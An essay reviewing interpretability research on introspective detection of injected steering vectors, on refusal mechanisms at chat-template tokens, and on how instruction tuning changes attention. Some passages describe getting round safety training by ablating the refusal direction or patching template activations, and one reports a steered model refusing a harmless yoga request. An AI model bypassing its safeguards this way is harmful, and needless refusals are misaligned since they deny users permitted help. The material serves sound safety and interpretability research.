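The task comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). To make a steering vector for bread, Macar and colleagues record the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. They then add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model reads a new prompt. In that prompt, a researcher says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in Lindsey's tests, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the vector was added at the right layer and strength.

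Adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is, so naming the concept correctly is weak evidence that the model noticed the injection. But the vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so a model that answers yes with an injection and no without one must somehow respond to the injection itself. Macar and colleagues therefore concentrate on detection. In Gemma, they injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, usually adding four times the vector (strength 4). Another language model judged whether each answer claimed to notice an injected thought, and it counted incoherent answers as no.

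### The ability at each training stage

The Gemma base model answered yes in about 40% of injected trials and 42.3% of controls, so it did not distinguish between them. The instruct model never answered yes in the controls. Its hit rate was 10.8% at strength 2 and about 39% at strength 4.

The model has a perfect record on control trials when the prompt gives a trial number from 1 to 10, but with some other numbers it reports thoughts that nobody injected. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made it report apples.

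The base model got the conversation in plain text, with turns labelled "User" and "Assistant", which is fairer than using a chat template. The instruct model still discriminated in plain text, though less often, so the template doesn't explain the gap between the models. Solved examples might have helped the base model, but the prompt contained none.

In OLMo, the base model and the SFT checkpoint raised many false alarms. The DPO checkpoint was the first to have almost no false alarms and a moderate hit rate. To find out what in DPO caused the change, Macar and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint with LoRA in several ways, each time for one pass over the same 5,000 preference pairs from Ai2's data.

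| OLMo-3.1-32B | Hits minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| LoRA with standard DPO | +14.4 |
| LoRA with DPO, no reference model | +12.8 |
| LoRA with another contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| LoRA with DPO, starting from the base model | +8.4 |
| LoRA with DPO, preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| LoRA with SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
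| LoRA with SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 |
| LoRA with DPO, preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The model learns to detect anomalies from the contrast between good and bad responses. Training it to imitate the preferred responses doesn't produce this ability, and neither does DPO with random labels. Applying DPO to the base model also produces it, so SFT isn't a necessary first step.

A model that ignored the injection would score zero. The negative scores may arise because a strong injection garbles some answers, which the judge then counts as no. That would lower the hit rate of a model that often answers yes, but not its false alarm rate. If so, the scores understate how sensitive the base and SFT models are.

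The preference pairs cover ordinary subjects such as maths, code and science, and contain no injections. Macar and colleagues could remove any one subject without losing the effect. Training on multilingual pairs alone gave a gain of 14.9 points and maths pairs alone 7.8, though safety pairs alone gave only 3.8 ± 2.7. Training a model to prefer one solution to a maths problem over another can't teach it what an injected vector looks like. Whatever responds to the injection in OLMo must either have been there already or be a by-product of training for something else.

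The same recipe worked much less well in Gemma. DPO on the Gemma base model reached +4.6 points at best, against +38.2 for Google's instruct model, so most of Gemma's ability comes from some part of its post-training that 5,000 pairs don't reproduce. Macar and colleagues traced the circuit in Gemma, which has public transcoders, but studied the training stages mainly in OLMo. They did not show that DPO builds the Gemma circuit, and they say they haven't identified how post-training produces the change.

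### How the circuit works

Without an injection, the instruct model answers "No" because certain features in its later layers promote that answer. Macar and colleagues call these gate features. An injected concept activates many other features soon after layer 37. These "evidence carriers" suppress the gate features, so the model can answer yes.

A simplified formula for the activation of a gate is

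$$g = \text{ReLU}\left(b - \sum_i w_i e_i\right)$$

where $b$ is the gate's default activation, $e_i$ is the activation of evidence feature $i$, and $w_i$ is how strongly that feature suppresses the gate. Suppose $b$ is 8 and the model answers yes when $g$ falls below 3. With no injection, $g$ is 8 and the answer is no. If injecting "garlic" produces evidence that adds up to 6, $g$ falls to 2 and the answer is yes. If "silk" produces only 4, $g$ is 4 and the model misses it. The real model detected garlic in every trial and silk in none.

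Injecting the opposite of a vector activates different evidence features, which also suppress the gate. The gate's activation is therefore highest with no injection and falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction, forming an inverted V.

This shape helps rule out a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors point in a direction that promotes "yes". Reversing a vector reverses its effect along any single direction, so a vector and its opposite could not both promote "yes" that way. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detects and injected the difference between their vectors, in both directions. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that the model seldom detects.

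The causal evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. One takes a run with an injection and resets parts of the network to the activations they have without it. The other copies the activations of those parts from a run with an injection into a run without one.

| Intervention in Gemma3-27B instruct | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the layer-45 MLP | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Reset the top gate features (up to 200) | 39.5% | 10.1% |
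| Copy the gates' values into runs without an injection | 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Reset 441,000 evidence features | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy the evidence features' values into runs without an injection | 0% | about 10.5% |

Of all the components after the injection, the layer-45 MLP had the largest effect when reset, and it was the only one whose output clearly raised detection when copied into a run without an injection. It also contains the highest-ranked gate, which in ordinary text is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "a resounding NO".

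The gates are better established than the evidence features, because a small set of gates makes a large difference in both kinds of test. The evidence features are much more diffuse. The 441,000 features make up about 7% of all the transcoder features in the layers after the injection, and copying all of them produces little detection. But they do affect the gates. When Macar and colleagues ablated the top gate's evidence features, its activation during an injection roughly doubled. Some evidence features relate to the concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal phrases.

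No single attention head mattered in Gemma, and resetting whole attention layers had little effect. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, however, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that specific heads do matter in three post-trained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They inject a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or at none, and the model must give that word's label or answer "none". A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer largely determine which position it reports. In one test, they gave the middle-layer heads activations from an injection at one position and the later heads activations from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the middle-layer heads' position in 3% to 5%.

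Zou and colleagues criticise the Gemma study for relying on transcoders, which only approximate the model, and on a language model as judge. But their task also differs, since it requires the model to find a location, and attention heads move information between positions. Both circuits may be real, in which case the layer-45 gate is one mechanism for one task in one model. A search for the same gate in another model could fail even if that model detects injections.

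### Is the circuit absent from the base model?

The abstract of the Gemma study says that the circuit is absent in base models, but the body of the paper describes the main gate's inverted V as "substantially weaker" in the base model. It reports that a gate at layer 50 lacks the pattern altogether. For the main gate, then, post-training would have strengthened an existing pattern.

Even the weaker pattern is hard to interpret, because Macar and colleagues used transcoders trained on the instruct model for every version of Gemma. These transcoders can miss a computation that the base model does slightly differently. The injections also differ between models, since each model received vectors made from its own activations.

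The team also repeated the component tests on the base model, and no single attention layer or MLP had a meaningful effect. This adds little to the behavioural result. Injections don't change how often the base model answers yes, so the tests had no effect to locate.

The published comparison of features covers the gates but not the evidence carriers. The base model very likely has features for geological terms and interjections, because it needs them to predict text. It also needs something that predicts the word "no". Post-training might have added the way these features work together on this question, by making the gate active just before the answer and enabling the evidence features to suppress it. In the earlier table, that would count as a new role or a new connection for old components, which is a smaller change than adding a computation with no counterpart in the base model.

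A base model can report some disturbances in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences in plain text, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked which sentence someone had altered. When the vector was four times as long as a typical activation and was added at the first layer, the model gave its highest score to the right number 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy was 37.7% when the vector was added at layer 6.

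The model's activations contain the information needed for this task before the model learns to use it. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even before pretraining, when the network's weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for one trained on shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, it was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. According to Rubin and colleagues, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the ability to locate a disturbance emerges during pretraining.

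This weakens any claim that base models have no access to such changes, but it doesn't refute the finding about yes-or-no detection, as Rubin and colleagues acknowledge. Their setup establishes that a sentence may have been altered, and the model only has to pick the strangest of nine, not decide whether anything is strange enough to report. Adding a large vector at the first layer is also close to changing the input text. Zou and colleagues found that post-trained models use different heads to detect whether a change occurred and to locate it, so a base model could plausibly be able to locate a change without being able to tell whether one occurred.

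### A new circuit or a new default answer?

The two main readings differ in which part of the gate's formula post-training changed. If post-training built a new circuit, the weights $w_i$ are new, so the evidence features did not suppress the gate in the base model. If it only added a default "No", the base model already had these weights and post-training changed $b$.

Both readings predict that the base model will fail the task. With $b$ at zero, the gate is inactive with or without an injection, so evidence of an injection has nothing to suppress and the model answers "yes" equally often in both cases. The "yes" rates of 40% and 42% therefore don't distinguish between the two readings. They do count against a third possibility, that the base model already had a sensitivity that pushed the answer directly toward "yes", because it should then have answered "yes" more often after an injection.

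The gate's shape is more informative. If $b$ were 2 in the base model and the weights were the same as in the instruct model, the gate would fall from 2 to 0 as the injection grew stronger, producing a weaker inverted V. If the weights were zero, the gate would stay flat. The "substantially weaker" pattern in the main gate therefore fits the new-default explanation somewhat better, while the missing pattern at layer 50 fits either a new circuit or a default too low to detect. Since the transcoders may distort both results, neither explanation has a clear advantage.

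Some post-trained models are more sensitive to injections than their answers suggest, which is further evidence for a default "No". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, removed the vector, and then asked the model about the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without. When they converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, they found that a strong preference for "yes" after an injection appeared in the later layers and then faded in the last two or three.

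Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, saw the same thing in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On injected trials where the models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in controls, and later layers then lowered it.

Macar and colleagues also raised Gemma's hit rate without teaching it much. Removing the refusal direction, the direction that makes the model decline requests, increased hits at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector and added it at layer 29 on every trial, which improved detection by about 75 points on concepts not used in training, still with no false alarms. In the toy example, lowering $b$ from 8 to 6 would have a similar effect. The gate would fall to 2 for silk, so the model would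 detect it, but would stay at 6 without an injection. Macar and colleagues likewise conclude that the vector mostly amplifies what the model already has.

However, all of these models had already been through post-training. The experiments show that a default "No" hides sensitivity in the finished model, but post-training could have created that sensitivity. The same problem affects *Steering Awareness*, in which Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven instruct models to detect injections and raised the best one's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%. They argue that the training redirected an existing computation, because a linear map predicts how an injected vector changes as it passes through Gemma 2 9B about as well without the added training as with it. But the "base" model in their comparison is the instruct model, and the vector's predictable path through the layers does not show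 that the model already had a mechanism for detecting it.

### Is it detection at all?

A more sceptical reading is that injections push a model toward "yes" on any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that this explained the whole effect in their yes-or-no test. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), they found the same shift on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. If a model were also trained to answer "No" by default, this push would make it report injections without false alarms, even if it had no detector.

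This explanation fits the results in larger models less easily. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 points on factual questions with clear answers, although questions that the model tends to get wrong shifted by up to 25.8 points. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many layers, it reported injections in another model as readily as in itself. At the other layers, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these absurd claims, so part of the effect remains after the controls.

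The remaining detection ability may be a response to anything unusual. Lederman and Mahowald found that models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept; about three quarters of Qwen's were "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to detect injections, often labelled these trials as injections too. Even with a separate option for manipulated prompts, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

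These results count against calling the ability introspection in a strong sense, but the circuit is still real. They also change where to look for its origin. A base model could well benefit from registering that a text has taken an unexpected turn, whereas it has no obvious use for detecting steering vectors, and some of Gemma's evidence features respond to interjections and sudden transitions. Not all post-trained models have the ability. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models, and none could tell better than chance whether their computation had changed, although the information was present inside them.

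Preference training probably gives OLMo a reliable default answer of "no" and lets an existing response to anomalies change that answer. It is unknown whether training also creates the link between the two. The effect is larger in Gemma, which makes a new mechanism more plausible there. Researchers could test this by giving the Gemma base model a prompt with several solved control trials, all answered "No", to establish the default without showing it an example of an injection. If injections then made the model answer "yes", and did so much less on unrelated questions with the same default, the sensitivity would predate post-training. If the model kept answering "no" even with other prompts and injection settings, that would favour a new connection.

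## Safety decisions made at chat-template tokens

An assistant that declines a harmful request usually does so from the first word of its reply. The tokens just before that word belong to the chat template. Most base models have had little or no training on these tokens, so any function they have comes from post-training. If the model reads its decision to refuse from them, post-training must at least have created a new route from the request through the template tokens to the reply.

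The chat template is a natural place to look for new mechanisms, and many of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B are active mainly on template tokens. But the claim that post-training creates a new route for information is much weaker than the claim that it creates a new computation. At the end of its prompt, a base model also has to gather the information that determines the next word. And some parts of a template, such as line breaks and the word "assistant", are ordinary text that the model knows from pretraining.

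### Six safety-tuned models

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that tuned models rely too heavily on the template when deciding whether to refuse, which they call template-anchored safety alignment. They studied two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length. Equal length matters because an attention head spreads its weight over all earlier tokens, so a longer instruction would tend to get more of it.

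They first measured where the last token of the template attends. Let $\alpha_R(\ell,h)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays from that token to a region $R$, summed over the region's tokens and averaged over the prompts. The attention shift is

$$\delta_R(\ell,h) = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(\ell,h) - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(\ell,h)$$

Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the instruction and 15% on the template when the instruction is harmless, but 45% and 28% when it is harmful. The shift is then −0.15 for the instruction and +0.13 for the template. Across all heads, the shifts had a longer positive tail for the template and a longer negative tail for the instruction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, one head's attention moved from the noun "tea" in the instruction to the word "assistant" in the template when the instruction was harmful.

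The averages for two of the models show that the pattern is not uniform.

| Average attention shift | Before the instruction | Instruction | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.005 | −0.05 | +0.045 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | +0.153 | −0.178 | +0.025 |

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so any attention the instruction loses must go to other tokens. In Llama 3, 90% of it went to the template. In Llama 2, only 14% did, and nearly all the rest went to the first token of the input, where attention often goes when a head has nothing useful to copy.

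Attention weights alone don't show that a model uses the information it attends to, so Leong and colleagues also patched activations. They ran a harmful prompt and replaced the information that attention heads copy from either the instruction or the template with the information from the matching harmless prompt. They always left out the last token and patched the most important heads first. They computed a compliance score by projecting the final activation onto the average difference between activations on harmless and harmful prompts, then measured how much of the gap between the two prompts' scores each patch closed.

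Patching the template in a small number of attention heads closed much of the gap. Patching the instruction did little, and in most models it closed far less of the gap than patching the template, no matter how many heads were included. Interfering with the template positions alone while a model wrote its reply also made the model comply with many requests it would normally refuse.

This is good evidence that information the model uses to refuse passes through the template, but weaker evidence that the model makes its decision there. The template tokens come after the instruction, so they already contain whatever earlier layers computed about it. When the researchers patched the instruction, they left the template's copy of that information in place. The value fetchers in the entity-tracking study raised the same problem. The compliance score separated the two kinds of prompt with 98.7% accuracy,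 but one kind was both harmful and normally refused, so the score can't distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse.

Two further results suggest that other tokens can do the same job as the template tokens, because the direction for harm also appears outside the template. Leong and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers of the activations, to detect harm at template positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes from the middle layers also detected harmful text in the first 50 tokens of replies, where there are no template tokens. The team then used such probes to monitor replies and push the model toward refusal, which cut the success rates of three kinds of attack on Gemma-2-9B from 62–94% to 0–12%.

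The other result comes from a single case in Gemma-2-2B. When the instruction ended in a quotation mark, the middle-layer activations at that mark had a large causal effect on refusal, much like those at template tokens. Leong and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that language models store information about a passage at its punctuation. If they are right, the role of template tokens in refusal may come from a mechanism the model learned in pretraining.

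Leong and colleagues' data support their claim that these models rely on the template and that this reliance makes them vulnerable. The data can't show that post-training created the reliance, because the study compared harmful and harmless prompts within each of six safety-trained models and included no base model. A base model might collect information about harm at the end of its prompt in the same way.

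### The refusal direction in base models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did include base models in an older study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each chat model, they measured activations at the template tokens after the instruction, subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, and selected the most effective of the resulting vectors. Removing this refusal direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

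To test whether safety training had created the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran four of the chat models and their base versions on 128 harmful and harmless instructions. They measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

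This result is the best evidence here that the content predates post-training, but it covers less than the conclusion suggests. The researchers measured at a line break they added after the instruction. They gave the chat models only the opening part of the template and the base models none of it, so the comparison includes no template tokens between the request and the reply. It shows that a base model has the information before those tokens would appear, but not what the model would do with it at those tokens.

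The name "refusal direction" is also misleading in a base model. Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from requests that were both harmful and refused, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Base models don't refuse such requests, so the direction they share with the chat models probably represents harmful content. The team measured only similarity and did not test whether adding the direction to base models would make them refuse.

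Arditi and colleagues found that in Qwen 1.8B Chat, the eight heads that add most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attend to the instruction, which conflicts with the account by Leong and colleagues. Qwen is not among the six models in the template study, and a head can attend mostly to the instruction while still shifting somewhat toward the template when a request is harmful. But in this model at least, much of the refusal signal seems to come directly from the request.

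### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

If the base model contributes a representation of harm and post-training adds the decision to refuse, the two should be separable in the post-trained model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that they are separable and are clearest at different tokens. They started from the observation that instruction-tuned models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing.

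Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying the exceptions, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they were closer to accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern, grouping with other harmless requests at the first position and with refused harmful requests at the second. The activations thus reflect harmfulness at the last token of the request and the model's upcoming decision to accept or refuse at the last token of the template. Among nearby positions, the researchers found the grouping by harmfulness only at the last token of the request.

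The researchers derived a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so to distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

| Request | Normal answer | Direction added | New answer |
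|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Refusal | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Refusal | No |

The second row is weak evidence because the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, including "No", and this would have hidden any change in the model's judgement. The last row is more informative. A direction that meant "this is harmful" should have reinforced "Certainly", but Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". They describe it as a fairly shallow signal that elicits refusal words, which may not amount to a decision to decline.

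Later studies have largely confirmed the separation. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families and finds that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read the template token in 15 models. When set to the same false-alarm rate as the models' own refusals, the monitors caught 43.9% of harmful prompts, 7.4 percentage points more than the refusals did. The study attributes the gain to a finer reading of the model's decision about whether to refuse, since ordinary refusal directions were tied to that decision just as closely and caught about as many prompts. A monitor at the template may therefore miss a harmful request for the same reason that the model answers it.

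All of this work concerns tuned models, so it can't show directly what post-training added. Zhao and colleagues say they chose instruction-tuned models over base models because people use them in practice. The models seem to recognise harm by the end of the request, before the template tokens that follow it. Zhao and colleagues also found that this signal barely changed when further training made models accept harmful requests, so it seems largely independent of whether the model refuses. If post-training built something new, it is more likely to be the step from recognising harm to producing a refusal.

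The base-model result doesn't settle whether post-training creates that step. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from template tokens, where the refusal decision dominates, yet the same direction also responds to harmful requests in base models. The direction may mix harm and refusal, because nearly all their harmful prompts were refused, or base models may already have something like a refusal signal from training on many texts in which people object to such requests. Repeating the four-way comparison of requests on a base model would not distinguish these explanations, because a base model has no refusals of its own to compare.

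### Template tokens in the middle of a reply

The template tokens that open the assistant's turn, called the assistant header, normally appear only once before each reply, so the effects of their position and their identity are hard to separate. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, separated them by inserting the header again in the middle of a reply. They intended this as a defence, because tuned models seldom refuse once a harmful reply is under way. After 500 tokens of such a reply, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets. Inserting the header raised this to between 79% and 94%.

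Harm is also easier to detect at the header than at the end of the reply. A linear probe on the header's activations distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in several model families, clearly outperforming a probe on the reply's last token. However, the harmful replies in the training data all came from one GPT model that the team had deliberately misaligned, while the harmless ones came from other sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise that model's style. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probe also stopped nearly all attacks that made Gemma write harmful text in its own words, and it flagged only 0.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

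The comparison between inserted tokens is the most direct evidence on whether post-training created this mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, any special token from the header, or just the word "assistant", gave a much clearer signal than a line break in the same place. The model could draw on the same preceding text in each case, so a general tendency to summarise at the end of a passage can't explain the difference. Post-training is the obvious source of the tuned model's special treatment of header tokens, although a base model may have learned some of the association from web text, where "assistant" often comes before a polite refusal.

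In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues applied transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 to the instruction-tuned version. Seven features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful reply, then became strongly active at the inserted header, especially at the word "model", which Gemma's template uses instead of "assistant". Since the transcoders learned these features from the base model, the base model's MLPs must compute something along the same directions. This suggests that post-training gave existing features a new trigger. But the experiment used only one prompt, and transcoders trained on the base model could easily have missed any new features.

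This paper uses "base model" throughout to mean the chat model without the added defence, so its comparisons are not with a pretrained model. Similarly, the "base model" in one experiment in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) is Llama-2-7B-chat before further training on medical data. That study notes that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction, but adding the original direction at the new layer still made the medical model more resistant to one kind of attack. The representation can therefore stay usable when its location changes, at least between two tuned models.

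### How much of it is new

Taken together, the evidence suggests that tuned models read an old representation of harm at a new place. The five possible claims fare differently.

| What post-training did | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Made an old circuit stronger | Possible, but not enough | Strengthening alone would not give the template tokens their special effect |
| Connected an old circuit to a new input | Most likely | Base models already separate harmful from harmless requests, and features learned from a base model respond to the header |
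| Gave old components a new role | Plausible | The refusal direction causes refusals in chat models, but its effect in base models is untested in these studies |
| Made new connections between old components | Likely, extent unknown | Information must reach the template and influence the reply, perhaps through heads that already summarised text |
| Created a computation with no counterpart | No good evidence | The studies that locate the decision at the template did not look for it in a base model |

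The second and third claims are the hardest to tell apart. A researcher could test them by adding the refusal direction to a base model during a plain-text conversation. If the base model began to refuse, the path from this direction to refusal would have existed before post-training, and post-training would only have connected that path to a new input. If adding the direction had no effect, as when Ward and colleagues tried to make a base model backtrack, post-training would have given the direction a new role.

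The main experiment missing from this literature is patching by region on a base model and on each later training stage. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have the necessary public checkpoints. Since a base model rarely refuses, its prompt would first need a few example exchanges in plain text, with the turns labelled "User" and "Assistant". Some examples would need to show refusals for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a request for a file that the assistant can't open. Otherwise the model could copy the rule for refusing harmful requests from the prompt. The experiment would compare the probability of a refusal with that of an ordinary answer, which avoids a score built from harmful and harmless prompts.

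The researcher would then patch either the request or the tokens between the request and the reply, including the label "Assistant:". If patching the tokens in between already had the larger effect in the base model, reliance on the template would have begun in pretraining and carried over to new tokens. If patching the request had the larger effect in the base model, but patching the template did after SFT or DPO, post-training would have changed where the model reads the signal, and comparing checkpoints would show when. If the base model followed the other examples but never refused harmful requests, the experiment would not settle the question. The researcher would then have to look inside the network for the missing step between the harm signal at the end of the request and the first word of the reply.

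## Attention shifted toward instructions by instruction tuning

Harmful requests are a special case of an older, broader claim that instruction tuning makes attention heads attend more to the instruction in any prompt. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions paired with responses, often followed by preference training. If the claim is true, training may have given a head a new function by changing its weights so that it selects different words or copies different information. Alternatively, the head may have the same function as in the base model, such as finding the words that determine what comes next, and attend more to instructions because earlier layers mark them more clearly or the prompt contains new tokens.

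### Instruction verbs

The claim goes back to Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*. They compared the 7-billion versions of LLaMA and Mistral with the tuned models Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, and began by asking how much each word of a response depends on each word of the prompt:

$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_{m \setminus n})$$

Here $y_m$ is a word of the response, $Z_m$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and $Z_{m \setminus n}$ is the same text without prompt word $n$. They estimated this difference from gradients, rescaled the scores so that the most important prompt word for each response word gets 10, set scores of 7 or less to zero, and combined the rest into a density:

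$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\right)^{1/4}}$$

A prompt word that scores 10 for a single response word has a density of 1. If it scores 10 for each of sixteen response words, its density is 8. Density is therefore higher for prompt words that influence the whole response.

After further normalisation, instruction words had a higher average density in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets of prompts (1.13 against 0.94, 1.56 against 1.27, and 1.34 against 1.18). Within Vicuna, the density was also higher when the response followed the instruction than when it didn't. But the comparison between models uses each model's own responses. If LLaMA's responses more often fail to follow the instruction, they will depend less on it regardless of how the attention heads behave. Scoring the same response with both models would avoid this problem.

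Wu and colleagues derived word pairs from each head's query and key weights, which determine where the head attends. For each dimension of these weights, they found the 100 words that best match the query side and the 100 that best match the key side, then kept pairs of words that tend to occur together in ordinary text. They used the most frequent pairs to describe the head.

They then compared 45 instruction verbs, such as "write" and "classify", with 3,000 common verbs. For each verb, they counted the pairs containing it in each head before and after tuning. Among the heads where this count changed, they calculated the share where it rose. A share of 50% means the count rose in as many heads as it fell.

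| Layers | LLaMA: instruction verbs | LLaMA: common verbs | Mistral: instruction verbs | Mistral: common verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| 9–16 | 62.3% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| 17–24 | 52.2% | 50.9% | 66.9% | 53.0% |
| 25–32 | 43.5% | 48.7% | 57.0% | 52.1% |

Only the differences in the first eight layers are statistically significant (p = 0.005 for LLaMA and 0.011 for Mistral), and after a simple correction for eight comparisons, only LLaMA's would remain significant. The method is also most reliable in the early layers, because it matches the weights against word embeddings, while heads in later layers receive vectors that many earlier components have already changed.

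The method can show that tuning moved a head's query and key weights toward certain words. It can't show what the head copies from those words, because that depends on other weights. It also can't show whether the response depends on the head, and Wu and colleagues didn't ablate or patch any heads to find out. The table counts heads without measuring how much they changed, and about a third of the changed heads in LLaMA's early layers moved away from the average instruction verb. This is weak evidence that tuning strengthened existing heads, and it doesn't establish that any head gained a new function.

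### Attention with and without an instruction

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, measured how much an instruction changed the attention among a sentence's own words. They put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before sentences from five science articles and calculated the change using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. Their baseline was the difference in attention between two nearly identical releases of Vicuna.

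Adding the instruction changed attention by more than the yardstick in LLaMA, Vicuna, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 instructions with responses. The effect faded in the deeper layers of LLaMA but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. Replacing the instruction with five random words did not produce this rise. Tuning changed attention little on plain sentences, where only one of four tuned models, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, differed from LLaMA by more than the yardstick.

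So the base model already processes a sentence differently when it follows an instruction, and tuning extends that difference to the layers closest to the output. For the early layers, this fits the view that attention heads keep the function they had before tuning. For the deeper layers, the result is ambiguous because Gao and colleagues averaged over all the heads in a layer. A few heads may have changed their function, or many may have kept it and received different inputs from the layers below.

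### Heads for instructions and heads for demonstrations

Causal evidence about individual attention heads came later. A model can infer that its task is to name capitals from either demonstrations ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago") or an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city"). In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that models use to infer the task from each kind of prompt, across about 50 such tasks.

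They averaged each head's output at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted this average into an uninformative prompt, with the demonstrations' answers shuffled or the instruction replaced by unrelated text, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For each model and type of prompt, they selected the 20 heads with the largest effects. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is called a function vector. In the best models, adding the function vector from instruction prompts to the residual stream raised accuracy on prompts without any instruction from under 20% to over 50%.

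The lists for instructions and demonstrations shared 7 heads in both the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Chance would give fewer than one shared head, but most heads on each list were not on the other. The table gives the average effect of a listed head, in percentage points of probability.

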